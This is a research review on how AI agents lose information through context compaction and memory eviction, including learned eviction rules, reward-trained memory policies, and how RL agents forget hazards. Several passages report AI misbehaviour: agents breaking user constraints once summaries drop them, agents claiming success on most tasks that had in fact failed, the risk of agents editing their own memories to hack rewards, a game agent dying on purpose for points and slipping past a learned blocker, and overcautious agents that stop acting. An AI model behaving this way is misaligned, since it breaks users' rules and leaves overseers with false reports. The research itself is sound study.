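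Min and Chen's solution deletes entries that have no source and leaves the rest unchanged. It raised the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%. The method doesn't count the original task instruction as a source, because that instruction always stays in the context. If a system also summarises the user's messages, the filter would need to count them as a source, or it could delete a prohibition the user had stated.

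### Why task scores can miss the loss

Salle and colleagues tested compaction in long jobs that involved reproducing research papers, rebuilding software or training small language models. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and about twice at the highest. Scores barely changed across thresholds for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had the longest contexts of the models that compacted regularly. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, scored 0.38 on reproducing research papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 and above.

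The summaries preserved the rules less well. The software task came with three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73, even though the prompt asked for constraints that should persist.

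The same thing happens when people work with an agent. In 44 real coding sessions, users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries that followed omitted 6.2% of the constraints on what to build, 35.9% of those on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone.

Salle and colleagues explain the difference by where the information is stored. An agent that loses track of its progress can reread the files it has written. But a prohibition is often recorded only in the conversation, and finished code doesn't show that the user wanted a review before each change. The researchers also suspect that summarisers tend to keep what the agent needs to continue, which rarely includes prohibitions.

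*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) provides evidence for this explanation with newer models. It uses 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, compacts the history partway through to about a tenth of its length, and lets the agent finish. Across twelve models used to write the summaries, the average success rate was 56.7%. The rate was 68.5% with Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve, and 59.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

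The later the compaction, the worse the agent did on web research and the better it did on programming.

| Point of compaction | Web research | Programming | Programming with no summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| Halfway | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| Three-quarters | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

The last column shows what the agent achieved from the partly edited files alone. As a programming task goes on, the files contain more and more of the work, whereas the findings of a web search exist only in the context. Some failures may be due to a step limit as well as lost information, because the agent had to finish in no more steps than the original successful run.

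Chen and colleagues show that strong models still lose information that matters for the task when no file contains it. They repeated the task instruction to the agent after each compaction, so their results don't show whether these newer models are better at keeping prohibitions.

Agents don't always break a rule after a summary drops it. In the software tasks, they broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% of cases where the summary had kept it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the coding sessions, they violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that later became relevant and 26 of the 137 preserved ones, which is also inconclusive. Claude Opus 4.6 usually broke the rules before its first compaction, so a summary can't have caused those violations.

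These low rates are compatible with Chen's 38%. A lost rule causes harm only if a situation arises where it applies and the agent then chooses the forbidden action. Chen's episodes always ended with a forbidden request, but half of the constraints dropped in the coding sessions never came up again. Similarly, if the robot's noon summary omits the supervisor's ban on the east corridor, the shift still ends normally unless an afternoon order requires that corridor, as an order for aisle 7 would.

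## Eviction rules learned from data

For most of the eviction rules described so far, designers decided in advance what makes a record worth keeping. A system can also learn this by checking which of its past records turned out to matter.

Eviction is harder to learn than retrieval. Retrieval can compare each record with the order the warehouse robot has just received, but an eviction rule has to estimate how useful a record will be for any order that might still arrive. *Beyond Heuristics* (2025) notes that memory operations can have an immediate downside and a benefit that comes much later, if at all. Mistakes are also hard to learn from, because if the robot evicts a warning and then falls, nothing in its store shows that the warning would have helped.

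### A scorer of a few kilobytes

Lia and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning What Not to Forget*, trained an eviction rule called LRE (Learned Relevance Eviction) for agents that fill their context during a long task. Each record is one action and its result. Once the prompt exceeds 2,048 tokens, LRE takes four steps:

1. It describes each older record with ten numbers, or features, such as its position in the task, its length, the number of digits in it and whether it reports an error. The features are causal, meaning that they depend only on the record and what came before it.
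2. It turns the features φ into a score between 0 and 1 by logistic regression, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ·φ)), where θ is a list of learned weights.
3. It divides each score by the record's length in tokens and keeps the records with the highest results, skipping any that would take the total over 2,048 tokens.
4. It puts the chosen records back in their original order, word for word, and adds the last five steps, which don't count towards the limit.

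The scorer for agents takes up 1.7 kilobytes and needs no language model. Dividing each record's score by its length is a quick way to fit as much estimated value as possible into a fixed space, but it puts long records at a disadvantage. A 600-token accident report with a score of 0.9 gets 0.0015 per token, while a 40-token note with a score of 0.3 gets 0.0075 and ranks ahead of it.

Lia and Mazumder tested LRE on 168 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now dated model. The table shows the share of tasks that passed every hidden test.

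| Memory | All tasks (168) | Easy (57) | Medium (48) | Hard (63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 44.0% | 57.9% | 43.8% | 31.7% |
| LRE | 41.1% | 73.7% | 37.5% | 14.3% |
| FIFO | 34.5% | 59.6% | 27.1% | 17.5% |
| Summariser | 26.2% | 57.9% | 16.7% | 4.8% |

One task shows why agents need to keep some text verbatim. The agent had to request $28 through a payment app, and every command needed the access token it had received at login. LRE kept the token, and the agent finished in 18 steps. With FIFO, the agent lost the token and spent 33 of its 49 steps logging in again. The summariser also dropped the token, much as summaries drop instructions during compaction.

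The comparison favours LRE in two ways. The FIFO agent kept only its last five steps and left the 2,048 tokens for older records empty, so it had less history. The summariser kept only one recent step word for word. When it kept five, its success rate rose to 35.4% on medium tasks and 12.7% on hard ones, close to LRE's. LRE's advantage over this version is clearer in prompt size, with a maximum of about 16,500 tokens on the hard tasks, compared with 35,200 for the summariser.

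On the hard tasks, FIFO solved 11 and LRE solved 9, a difference too small to show that FIFO is better. LRE failed fewer of the individual tests within those tasks, 52.2% against 64.8%. With its full history, the agent solved 20. Lia and Mazumder explain that hard tasks can need more information than the budget allows, in which case no eviction rule would be enough.

The same scorer also worked with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent solved 29.2% of the medium tasks using LRE and 10.4% using FIFO. Retraining the scorer on Gemini's own history did not change the success rate.

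### How a heeded warning gets the wrong label

LRE learns its weights from examples of useful and useless records. Lia and Mazumder ran an agent with its full history on 90 other tasks and labelled the records automatically. A record counted as useful if at least three later steps reused an identifier it introduced, such as a name or an access token. Under this rule, 43% of the records were useful. The share would have been 81% if the rule had required one later step, and 27% if it had required five.

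The label suits access tokens, but not every kind of record. When the researchers applied it to conversations, the resulting scorer ranked a relevant record above an irrelevant one 53% of the time on one benchmark and 62% on another. Guessing would give 50% on both. So for conversations they used a different label, based on whether a later answer repeated words from the record.

Warnings could be a worse case. Suppose the warehouse robot's history contains a lift code and a report of the collapsed floor at marker E7.

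| Record | What the robot does next | Later steps that mention the identifier | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lift code is 4471" | Uses the lift | 9, 14, 20, 26 | Useful |
| "Floor collapsed at E7" | Avoids E7 | None | Useless |
| "Floor collapsed at E7" | Keeps trying to cross E7 | 8, 12, 15 | Useful |

The label counts the warning as useful only if the robot ignores it. A scorer trained on many shifts in which such warnings worked could therefore learn that they are safe to evict. This is an inference from how the label works. Lia and Mazumder acknowledge the same risk for a constraint that a user states once and the agent then obeys, but their experiments don't test it.

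The effect may be weaker in practice. A robot that writes "avoiding E7" in each new plan would reuse the identifier, and the record would get the right label. LRE also has a feature for errors, so it could learn to keep accident reports if enough of them were labelled useful. A designer who knows about the problem can label warnings as useful directly.

### Policies trained by reward in the Room Environment

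Another approach trains the memory policy without labels, using the agent's performance instead. Two studies did this in the Room Environment, the simulated building in which an agent answers questions about where objects are.

*Short-Term-to-Long-Term Memory Transfer for Knowledge Graphs under Partial Observability* (Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez, 2026) trains an agent's network to decide whether to store or drop each fact the agent has just observed, while a fixed LRU rule handles eviction. The state consists of these new facts and the agent's long-term store. The network scores each fact separately because a joint choice over six facts would have 64 possible outcomes. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

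With a capacity of 128 records, the trained agent answered 38.9 of 100 questions correctly. The best fixed rule, which stored only facts that weren't already in the store, scored 32.0, and storing everything scored 29.7. The most successful version of the network used only the new facts, not the contents of the store.

Kim and colleagues also examined 560 of the agent's decisions. The agent kept its own location 98 of 100 times and the locations of objects that came up in questions 58 of 60 times. But it kept only 68 of 400 map links, and it dropped links to walls about as readily as links to other rooms. Walls are the closest thing to a hazard in this environment, but the agent has little reason to remember them because hitting one carries no penalty of its own.

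In *Neuro-Symbolic Meta-Policies for Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory under Partial Observability* (2026), the same three researchers trained a policy to choose the eviction rule. The state is the agent's whole memory, with each fact labelled as in their earlier graph agent. That agent used one fixed combination of rules for evicting, answering and exploring, but the new policy chooses a combination at each step, with FIFO, LRU or LFU for eviction. The reward is again 1 for each correct answer.

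The choice of eviction policy can affect whether an agent answers correctly. In one of their examples, the store holds an old sighting of Sarah in the living room that the agent has recalled five times, a newer sighting of her in the kitchen that it has recalled once, and the location of a lamp. LFU evicts the kitchen sighting, which may be the only correct answer to where Sarah is now, while LRU and FIFO evict the lamp's location.

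With a capacity of 512, the trained policy averaged 47.3 correct answers over five runs, and the best untrained controls averaged 46.3. Each had a standard deviation of about one point, so the difference may be due to chance. The choice of eviction policy could also make little difference at this capacity, because the store can hold most of the facts from an episode. Even with a smaller store, the trained policy could not learn to favour records of hazards, because FIFO, LRU and LFU all ignore what a record is about.

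### Language-model agents that learn to delete

In *Agentic Memory*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to manage its own memory. The state consists of the current context, the long-term store and the task. The model can write text or call one of six tools. Three tools add, update or delete stored records. The other three retrieve records into the context, summarise parts of the context or filter parts of it out.

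Each training task has three stages. The agent first encounters useful information in casual conversation. The software then clears the context and sends unrelated messages. Finally, the agent gets a question that depends on what it stored. The reward comes at the end and combines task performance and memory quality, with penalties for redundant storage, excessive tool use and an overly long context.

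The trained agent did better than the other memory systems tested on five benchmarks. Du reports that it learned to summarise results before its context filled up and to discard records that duplicated others. Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, also trained an agent to create, update, reorganise and delete its own records. Over 13 datasets, this agent did much better than agents that relied on a long context or ordinary retrieval on tasks where information changed, and it remained competitive on standard retrieval.

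The way Yu and colleagues assign credit could encourage harmful deletions. Their agent makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's reward r becomes

A = (r − μ)/(σ + ε)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every action in an attempt gets the same A, including a deletion made long before the final question.

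Suppose eight attempts at a question unrelated to the east corridor all produce the right answer, but in one of them the agent also deletes the warning about the corridor and earns an extra 0.05 for a tidier store. The advantage A is about 2.6 for that attempt and −0.4 for each of the others, so training makes the deletion more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation σ gives this tiny saving as much weight as a large one.

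Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Controlled Process*, left the language model unchanged and added a small controller, MemCon, that learns while the agent works. Its state is a rough description of the situation, including the type of task, how far the agent has got, whether it is repeating itself and how large the memory is. It has nine choices, which include retrieving more or fewer records, reusing an old plan, merging records, forgetting and doing nothing. After each task, the reward is

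r = (1 for success or −0.5 for failure) + 0.3 × (1 − T/T_max)

where T is the number of steps taken and T_max is the limit. The controller keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each choice in each state, and choices made earlier in a task get less credit.

MemCon raised average success on six benchmarks from 39.0% to 42.6% with GPT-4.1-mini, and from 60.9% to 69.3% with the newer GPT-6 Luna. Both comparisons used the same underlying store and one of three agent frameworks. These gains come from all nine choices together, so Jiang and colleagues also ran 400 tasks in a row with and without merging and forgetting to isolate their effect.

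| Tasks | Without merging and forgetting | With both |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 47% | 46% |
| 101–200 | 55% | 56% |
| 201–300 | 57% | 61% |
| 301–400 | 56% | 64% |

Each row covers only 100 tasks, so the eight-point gain at the end could partly be chance, but the steady rise suggests that clearing out the memory store becomes more valuable as it grows.

The controller learns this using only the result of the current task to evaluate each choice, so its training doesn't account for the long-term effects of deletions. A variant that also credited each choice with the results of the next few tasks did slightly better overall, at 57.3% compared with 56.8%.

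MemCon decides when to forget, and the underlying store selects which records to remove. The controller is designed to try every choice, including forgetting, at least once in each new state, so it has to make some harmful deletions to learn that they are harmful.

### The training signal from a rare hazard

Suppose the robot needs its warning about the floor on one delivery in 1,000, and on that delivery the warning turns a certain failure into a success. Ignoring the bonus for speed, losing the warning lowers MemCon's reward by 1.5 on that delivery, or by 0.0015 per delivery on average. If ordinary deliveries succeed 60% of the time, the reward has a standard deviation of about 0.73. The difference would then reach two standard errors only after about two million deliveries with the warning and two million without it.

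MemCon's reward is also the same for a late parcel as for a fall through the floor. A heavier penalty for accidents would help, but the controller would learn nothing from it until an accident happened. There is a 67% chance that the robot never needs the warning in 400 deliveries.

Discounting weakens the signal further when rewards are delayed. In their study of which facts to store, Kim and colleagues discounted rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step, so a reward 50 steps away counts for 8% of its value and one 100 steps away counts for 0.6%.

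If the robot keeps the warning and obeys it, there is no accident to learn from. The reward then reflects the storage the warning uses but not the falls it prevented. Du lists the deletion of safety-critical information as an open concern about learned forgetting, and warns that a policy trained on one set of tasks may fail on another.

### When the tasks change

*Which Memory Operation Drives Recovery?* tests what happens to an adaptive memory when an agent moves from programming problems to mathematics. It compares an agent without memory, one with fixed memory settings, one that adapts how it retrieves records, writes them and manages the store as it works, and three versions that each isolate the effect of a single operation. Each ran ten times, for 979 episodes per run.

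On the programming problems, memory raised accuracy from 39% to between 54% and 61%, and adapting how the agent managed its store helped most. After the switch, all the agents' results converged quickly, and their recovery depended mainly on how good the underlying model was at mathematics.

The result supports using a learned policy to manage a store while the tasks stay similar. It is weak evidence about whether such a policy deletes records that the agent will need after the tasks change, because the mathematics problems were easier and the model could mostly solve them without stored records. Returning to programming tasks after the mathematics would test this better.

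### Who should control deletion

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, argues that users should be able to delete an agent's memories and the agent should not. This is part of a set of four principles:

- People can interpret the agent's memories.
- Users can add or delete memories.
- Users can separate the memories from the rest of the system.
- The agent cannot edit its memories once it has formed them.

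The last principle is meant to prevent a form of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. If the reward depends on what the agent reports from memory, changing the memory may be easier than doing the job better.

An agent's reports can be unreliable even if it never edits its memory. In the AppWorld tests, agents with their full history reported success on 98.8% of tasks, but when Lia and Mazumder replayed their actions, only 44.0% had succeeded. A memory policy trained on those reports would learn mostly from false claims of success.

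DeChant also wants people to use agents' memories to monitor and explain what they did. A robot that deletes its record of a fall also deletes evidence that an investigator might need. Users who control an agent's memory can add warnings as well as preserve them. DeChant suggests giving agents records of undesirable actions they never took, so every robot in a warehouse could learn from one robot's fall.

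The practical case for letting agents manage their own memory is that they produce far more records than a user could review. A long job can fill the context many times, and the agent can't stop each time to ask what to delete. Results from Yu and colleagues and from Jiang and colleagues suggest that automated management also improves performance. Users make mistakes too. For example, someone clearing out old incident reports to protect privacy could delete the warning about the floor.

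Developers can automate deletion without giving the language model control of it. LRE is a separate program, so a developer can fix its rule and prevent the agent from changing it. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control For LLM Agents* criticises policies run entirely by a language model as costly and difficult to audit. It proposes deciding what to store using five factors that people can interpret.

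DeChant's objection is weaker when the originals remain in an archive the agent cannot edit, and strongest when the agent can permanently delete the only copy. Requiring a user to approve every such deletion would be impractical, but requiring approval to delete accident reports would take little time because there should be few of them.

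## How rare dangerous states are lost and how they can be kept

When the warehouse robot looked up its records directly, avoiding the east corridor led to the eviction of its only warning, and then to a second fall. If the robot instead chooses its turns with a value network that trains on a FIFO buffer, the cycle has an extra stage between the eviction and the second fall:

1. The robot falls, and training on the hazard record lowers the network's estimate for the corridor.
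2. The robot takes the long way round, and records of those deliveries push the hazard record out of the buffer.
3. Training keeps changing the network's weights, and no record corrects the estimate for the corridor if it rises.
4. The estimate for the corridor overtakes the one for the long way, and the robot turns in and falls again.

The third step can take a long time, so the second fall may come long after the eviction that made it possible. Other rules can lose the warning sooner. Eviction by surprise drops it once the network predicts the fall well, a store that keeps only successes never records it, and a summary can leave it out.

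In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first released in 2016), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues named the problem after Sisyphus, who had to push the same boulder uphill forever. They point out that a larger penalty doesn't break the cycle, because the penalty stops influencing the network once the record of it has left the buffer.

### An easy game that DQN kept losing

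Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate the cycle. A player stands on a hill at position s, between 0 and 1, and moves left or right at each turn:

s′ = s + 0.01a + noise

Here a is −1 or +1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward at each turn is s, so it increases with height, but the episode ends if the player falls off either end. A good policy is to move right when below a certain height and left when above it.

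A DQN agent quickly learned to avoid falling. With further training, however, it began moving right wherever it stood, and fell again. The researchers attribute this to the shape of the reward. Once the agent has stopped falling, its recent records all link higher positions to more reward, and none includes the edge. In Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, DQN also never stopped failing, and its failures eventually came at a constant rate.

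### Intrinsic fear

The remedy that Lipton and colleagues propose, intrinsic fear, adds a second network called the fear model. It estimates the probability F(s) that state s will soon lead to a catastrophe:

1. After a catastrophe, the agent copies the last few states before it into a danger buffer and the episode's earlier states into a safe buffer. The number of states that count as dangerous is the fear radius.
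2. The fear model trains on batches drawn half from each buffer, learning to output 1 for danger and 0 for safety.
3. When the value network trains on an ordinary transition, the agent subtracts a penalty from the target:

y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. The danger buffer never evicts anything, which is affordable only because catastrophes are infrequent.

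A stored fall affects the value network only when a batch includes it. The fear model has a wider effect because it adds a penalty to every record of a state near the danger, and an agent that still passes close to the edge keeps producing these records without falling.

In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Cart-Pole needed a radius of 20. With a shorter radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the runs that kept failing, the fear model gave no warning until the last five moves, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling.

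The researchers also tested the fear model on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. On Asteroids, it raised the score and reduced the number of lives lost. On Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a road, DQN scored nothing in the time allowed, but the agent with a fear model learned to cross. On Seaquest, the fear model raised the score, but the agent lost lives about as often as it did without it, perhaps because it could earn more points by risking them.

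Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε, where λ is the fear factor. With ε at 1%, this limit is 0.005 for the Atari games (λ = 0.5) but 0.4 for Adventure Seeker (λ = 40). The guarantee is therefore reassuring only if good routes stay far from danger. Junction 4 could be a problem for the robot, because every delivery passes through it and it may lie within the fear radius of the fall. The fear model uses only the state, so it would penalise arriving at the junction even when the robot was about to turn left.

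### Forgetting without eviction

Lipton and colleagues write that forgetting also occurs when an agent samples from all its past experience, because the dangerous states become an ever smaller share of it. Eviction therefore can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the robot keeps every record, including ten hazard records, and draws a batch of 32 every four steps. Between steps 100,000 and 1,000,000, it draws a hazard record about 184 times, or about once every 1,200 batches. Over the next nine million steps, it again draws one about 184 times, but only about once every 12,000 batches.

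Sampling the catastrophes more often did no better than ordinary DQN on the toy problems.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in an A3C agent, which normally has no replay buffer and discards each short stretch of experience after training on it. They made the bottom of the screen in the game Pong a forbidden zone. For about four hours, a person blocked every attempt the agent made to enter it. The Blocker, a classifier trained on that person's decisions, then took over. Each blocked attempt brought a penalty larger than the maximum reward for an episode.

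The agent mastered Pong but still tried to enter the zone about once every 100 episodes. To find out why, the researchers varied whether the network kept learning and whether the agent chose its actions partly at random. The table shows attempts per episode.

| Choice of action | Network still learning | Network frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most likely action | 0.079 | 0 |

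Stopping the learning helped, but removing the randomness while the network was still learning did not. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. Freezing the network is therefore safe only if the designer does it when that probability is low, and a robot with a frozen network can't learn about new dangers.

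This result shows that a network can lose a learned avoidance even without a replay buffer. It doesn't rule out discarded experience as the cause, though, because this agent discarded its experience every 20 steps. Like an agent with a FIFO buffer of 20 records, it no longer trained on the old penalties. Nijjer's experiment is better evidence that retention alone is not enough, because that agent kept every record and its actor still lost a skill.

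*Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (Ferguson and Law, 2018) describes this problem in a controller for a model car, which still crashed periodically in simulation after hundreds of millions of steps. Ferguson and Law tried catastrophe replay, which saves the starting state of any episode that ends in a negative reward and begins some later episodes from there. The car drove more cautiously, but its average reward didn't improve. A collision counted as −1 and reaching the target as +1, so fewer arrivals could have offset fewer crashes in the average. The method also deliberately causes extra crashes, which is acceptable only in simulation.

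### Separate buffers in recent work

These experiments are at least eight years old and used small networks. Recent work on safe reinforcement learning tends to assume the forgetting will happen and design around it.

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk. A safety network predicts whether the robot will avoid failure over the next H steps. Failures become rare as the robot improves, so the researchers store safe and unsafe experience in separate buffers and fill a fixed share of every training batch from each buffer. They expect the network would forget earlier failures without this split.

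The system uses the prediction to correct actions instead of penalising them. If an action would reduce predicted safety too much, the system makes the smallest change it estimates will fix the problem. Under random disturbances and on rough ground, the robot completed more episodes than one trained without the safety network. The best horizon was 25 steps, or half a second. With 50 steps, the system tended to become overcautious, and success could fall. The main experiments compare whole systems and horizons, so they don't show how much the separate buffers contributed.

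Two other systems protect different kinds of record. *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (2026) describes a robot that stores the actions of a separate safety controller in a second buffer. Every training batch includes some of these actions, so the robot learns from examples of what to do as well as from its own mistakes. *Self-ReSET* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. A monitoring model checks the model's reasoning as it unfolds. When the reasoning turns unsafe, the system saves the opening part and uses it to train the model to recover.

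A separate buffer preserves records of old hazards only if its own eviction rule keeps them. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes a buffer that stores how many steps each state was from danger. For some algorithms, the buffer discards samples from older policies so that the rest match the agent's current behaviour. A robot that stopped using the east corridor long ago would lose its record of falling there from such a buffer too.

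### What each kind of protection costs

| Method | What the designer must supply | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved quota | A test that recognises hazards as they occur | More hazards than slots |
| Rarity score | A measure of distance between records | Similar hazards make each other look common |
| Separate store, sampled at a fixed rate | Labels for danger and a sampling rate | The network overestimates danger |
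| Classifier that blocks actions | Many labelled examples | New dangers look unlike the examples |
| Written rule | A sound way to generalise from cases | The rule is too broad or out of date |

A quota for hazard records takes up little space, but it only keeps them available for sampling. If 10 of 10,000 records are hazard records and the agent samples uniformly, about 3% of batches of 32 will contain at least one.

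A separate store can put hazards in every training batch, but this distorts the probabilities the model learns. Suppose one state in 1,000 is dangerous, but half of the training examples are. When the classifier outputs a 99% chance of danger, the true chance is only about 9%. The standard correction multiplies the classifier's odds (99 to 1) by the true odds of danger across all states (1 to 999). A designer may accept some exaggeration where accidents would be severe, but uncorrected estimates would make the robot avoid many safe places.

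Rarity scores need no label for danger. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MLC-Agent*, use one to manage a memory shared by simulated delivery couriers. The rarity of a record m is its distance from the nearest record m′ already in the shared memory:

R(m) = min ‖m − m′‖

The system admits a record if its rarity exceeds one threshold or if the size of its value error, δ = γV(s′) − V(s), exceeds another. It can use the same scores to prune. However, if two couriers fall in the same corridor, their records are close together and both score low, so a system that scored all its records before pruning could delete both.

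The value error is also a poor guide to harm, because the formula leaves out the reward. Suppose the robot valued its position in the corridor at 5 before the fall, and the fall ends the episode, leaving no future value. Then δ is −5 whether the penalty was 1 or 100.

A hazard record may have little effect in this system even if it is not evicted. A courier acts on shared memory only if a credibility score is high enough, and the score rises with the share of good outcomes from the same decision. A record of a fall gets a low score, so the courier uses its learned policy instead, which may no longer reflect the danger.

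Classifiers avoid this by acting directly on the agent's choices. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier, the Blocker, on 120 catastrophic actions. It then blocked every attempt to enter the dangerous zone, even by an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering it. Labelling took four hours, because a person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation and one in 166 was catastrophic. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Labelling hazards therefore takes much less time early in training, before the agent learns to avoid them.

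The Blocker did less well in the game Road Runner, where the agent could gain points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. After 16 million frames, the agent found a way to die in the top corner of the screen, which probably looked unlike anything in the training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame but never reached zero. An agent with no oversight died 0.005 times per frame.

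### A store of unsafe cases for robot planning

A language-model agent can look up past accidents without training a network on them. The workshop paper *Learning Safe Robot Planning from Unsafe Experiences* (Zhao, Du and An, 2026) describes a system that does this. It stores each accident as a record of the command, the scene, the harm and the time. When the planner proposes a new command, the system searches for similar records and blocks the command if it finds a close match. For example, it blocked "push glass vase" because the command resembled an earlier case in which something broke, and the planner then chose to drive around the vase.

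The researchers started the store with ten violations and tested it in 50 scenarios with a wheeled robot.

| Method | Safe | Task success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 52% | 98% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 78% | 89% | 11% |
| Store of unsafe cases | 94% | 97% | 3% |

The improvement over fixed rules is encouraging because safety and task success both rose. But Zhao and colleagues call the experiments preliminary, and with 50 scenarios, each accounts for two percentage points. Over 200 interactions, the system condensed 78 cases into 12 general rules, such as blocking any push on a fragile object. A store could easily keep all 78 cases, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when there isn't room for every hazard record.

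### Dangers that an agent never checks again

Keeping a hazard record forever can cause the opposite error. If the robot never returns to the east corridor, it can't discover that builders have repaired the floor, or that the fall was bad luck.

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) describe the hot stove effect. A learner that repeats what has worked and avoids what hasn't will keep trying the options it overestimates and so correct its estimates of them, but it will stop trying the options it underestimates, so those errors remain.

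The bias remains even if the learner only tries the option less often, as Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves. Suppose an option's payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation σ. The learner tries it k times, then h more times if the average so far is positive and l more times if it isn't. Its final average is then off by an expected

−σ√k(h − l) / (√(2π)(k + l)(k + h))

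With σ = 1, k = 2, h = 10 and l = 1, the bias is −0.141, and 59% of learners end up with a negative average. Ten new results dilute a first average of +1 to an expected 1/6, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. The bias fades as the learner takes more samples, so it persists in a robot that never goes back. Denrell shows that perfectly rational learners are right on average, but under standard assumptions most of them still underestimate the option.

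Suppose every corridor in the warehouse has a 1% chance of an accident per crossing, and the robot permanently abandons a corridor after one accident there. By the time it would have crossed each corridor 100 times, it has abandoned 63% of them on average, even though all are equally dangerous.

Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, saw an extreme version of this in simulated navigation tasks. Their agent learned from demonstrations which states were safe and then explored within them. With too few demonstrations, it often failed to reach its goal, and training on those failures shrank the set of states it classified as safe. Eventually it predicted that every move would be unsafe and stayed at the starting point.

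One remedy, called optimistic forgetting, is to drop the agent's last 25 episodes from the buffer if their return was too low. On the simplest task, this cut the number of demonstrations the agent needed from 125 to 25. On another task, where the agent had never learned to reach the goal reliably, 125 demonstrations were now enough. The rule suits failures caused by the agent's own clumsiness. But a low return doesn't distinguish a harmless failure from a real accident, so the rule could also delete the only record of a new hazard.

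Denrell and March found that less reliable recall makes learners more willing to retry risky options, but also more likely to persist with bad ones. Eviction could therefore help a robot discover that a floor it had been avoiding is sound, but the robot would have to cross the floor to find out.

### Too much fear or too little

People who learn from experience often treat rare events as rarer than they are. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half of the students read the odds, and the other half learned them by clicking buttons to draw sample outcomes. In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Only 36% of those who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled.

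One cause was that the students drew few samples, typically about 15 per problem across both options. Across all problems, 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied. Another suggested cause is that people give extra weight to recent outcomes. A small FIFO buffer has both properties because it holds only the latest few samples.

Researchers disagree about how much of people's underweighting of rare events comes from small samples. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error alone doesn't explain all of it. In an agent with a limited store, sampling error is enough to cause underweighting, because the agent can't give any weight to a record it no longer has.

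Memory for extreme events partly offsets the underweighting of rare ones. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023) compared rare outcomes that were also the largest win or loss with rare outcomes that weren't. Participants saw what both options paid on every trial, so they saw an option's outcomes even when they avoided it. They still underweighted rare events, but less so when the events were extreme. They ignored the risk in 91% of choices when the rare outcome was getting nothing, and in 79% when it was the largest possible loss. A model that drew three past outcomes at random fitted the choices better when it was slightly more likely to draw extreme ones. A protected hazard store has a similar effect, but the designer sets how strong that effect is.

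### Checking a hazard without repeating it

A hazard record is easier to correct if it lists what it depends on. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a memory in which each episode links the situation and action to the consequence, the recovery, the underlying assumptions, the source and the agent's confidence. The memory would prioritise failures, near misses and successful recoveries. Near misses are especially useful because they provide evidence of danger without an accident.

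The researchers also want such memories to stay open to revision. New sensors, rules or conditions can make a record invalid, so the system should be able to check it again, give it less weight or forget it. They report no experiments testing the proposal and leave open when an agent should trust an old record. Still, if a hazard record noted that it assumes nobody has repaired the floor, it would be clear what evidence could cancel it.

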